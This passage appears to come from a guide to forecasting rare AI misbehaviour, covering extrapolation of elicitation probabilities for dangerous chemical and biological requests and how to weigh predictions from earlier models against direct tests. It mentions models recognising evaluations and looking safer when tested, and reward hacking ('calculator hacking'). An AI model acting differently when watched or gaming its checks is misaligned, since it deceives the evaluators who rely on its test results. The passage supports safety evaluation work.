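Jones and colleagues fit A and B to the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the line to larger n. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in magnitude from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds, and under the formula it shrinks by the same factor with every further tenfold increase in queries. The predicted probability is therefore about 0.2% for the worst query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000.

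They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the settings for this task. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. This takes less computation than measuring the probability of any useful answer, but the result is usually much smaller.

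A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell from such a forecast whether a failure is likely in the first week of use or not for years. The forecasts extended over at most three orders of magnitude, and the test queries came from the same source as the later queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model or users who find new uses for it.

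The method extrapolates across queries within one model, not from one model to another. Even a slight change in training could alter A and B, so evaluators have to measure the elicitation probabilities again for each release. Results from earlier models might provide a prior for B, but the study did not test this.

### When to rely on the prediction

Before testing, the evaluator should write down the forecast, its interval, the starting weight on the population and the highest acceptable failure rate. The next steps are:

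1. Check that the earlier models cover the new one's capabilities, training, settings and tools.
2. Run enough direct tests to detect an unacceptable rate. For a limit of 5%, this takes at least 60 trials, all without a failure.
3. Calculate how much weight the results leave on the population.
4. Check whether the model recognised the tests, and repeat them in a more realistic form if it did.

The evaluator can rely on the prediction when the new model passes the first check, the direct results agree with the forecast, and the failure is common and reversible enough to correct after release. For example, with 1 failure in 50 trials, the population in the earlier example keeps 94% of the weight, and the combined estimate of 2.1% is better supported than either source alone. A back-test on later models should also have shown that the predictor's usual error is small compared with the gap between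 the forecast and the limit. If the forecast is 2%, the limit is 5% and past forecasts were often off by a factor of five, the evaluator needs more direct tests.

When the model is outside the population, the failure would be severe or irreversible, or the forecast interval includes the limit, the prediction should be used only to choose tests, not as evidence that the model is safe. Disagreement between forecasts is a good guide to where testing is most valuable. Before GPT-5.4's outcomes were known, the forecasts from its simulation and from its predecessor's rate differed by a factor of 6.5 for calculator hacking, the widest gap in any of the 20 categories. Both forecasts were too low, but testers who looked for the widest gap would have chosen the category with the largest error.

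Evaluators should treat unexpectedly good results the same way. If earlier models failed 20% of the time and the new one never fails but often mentions being tested, evaluators should keep planning for a 20% failure rate until more realistic tests give a lower one.

The evaluator should discard the prediction when direct tests show a rate of misbehaviour well above the predicted range, or when a change in grading or software makes the old and new rates incomparable. After eight failures in 50 trials, the earlier models carry only 2.4% of the weight in the combined estimate, so it is clearer to report the direct result alone, which is 16% with a 95% interval of about 7 to 29%. The evaluator should then directly test the other behaviours predicted from the same earlier models, because whatever made the first prediction fail may have changed those behaviours too.
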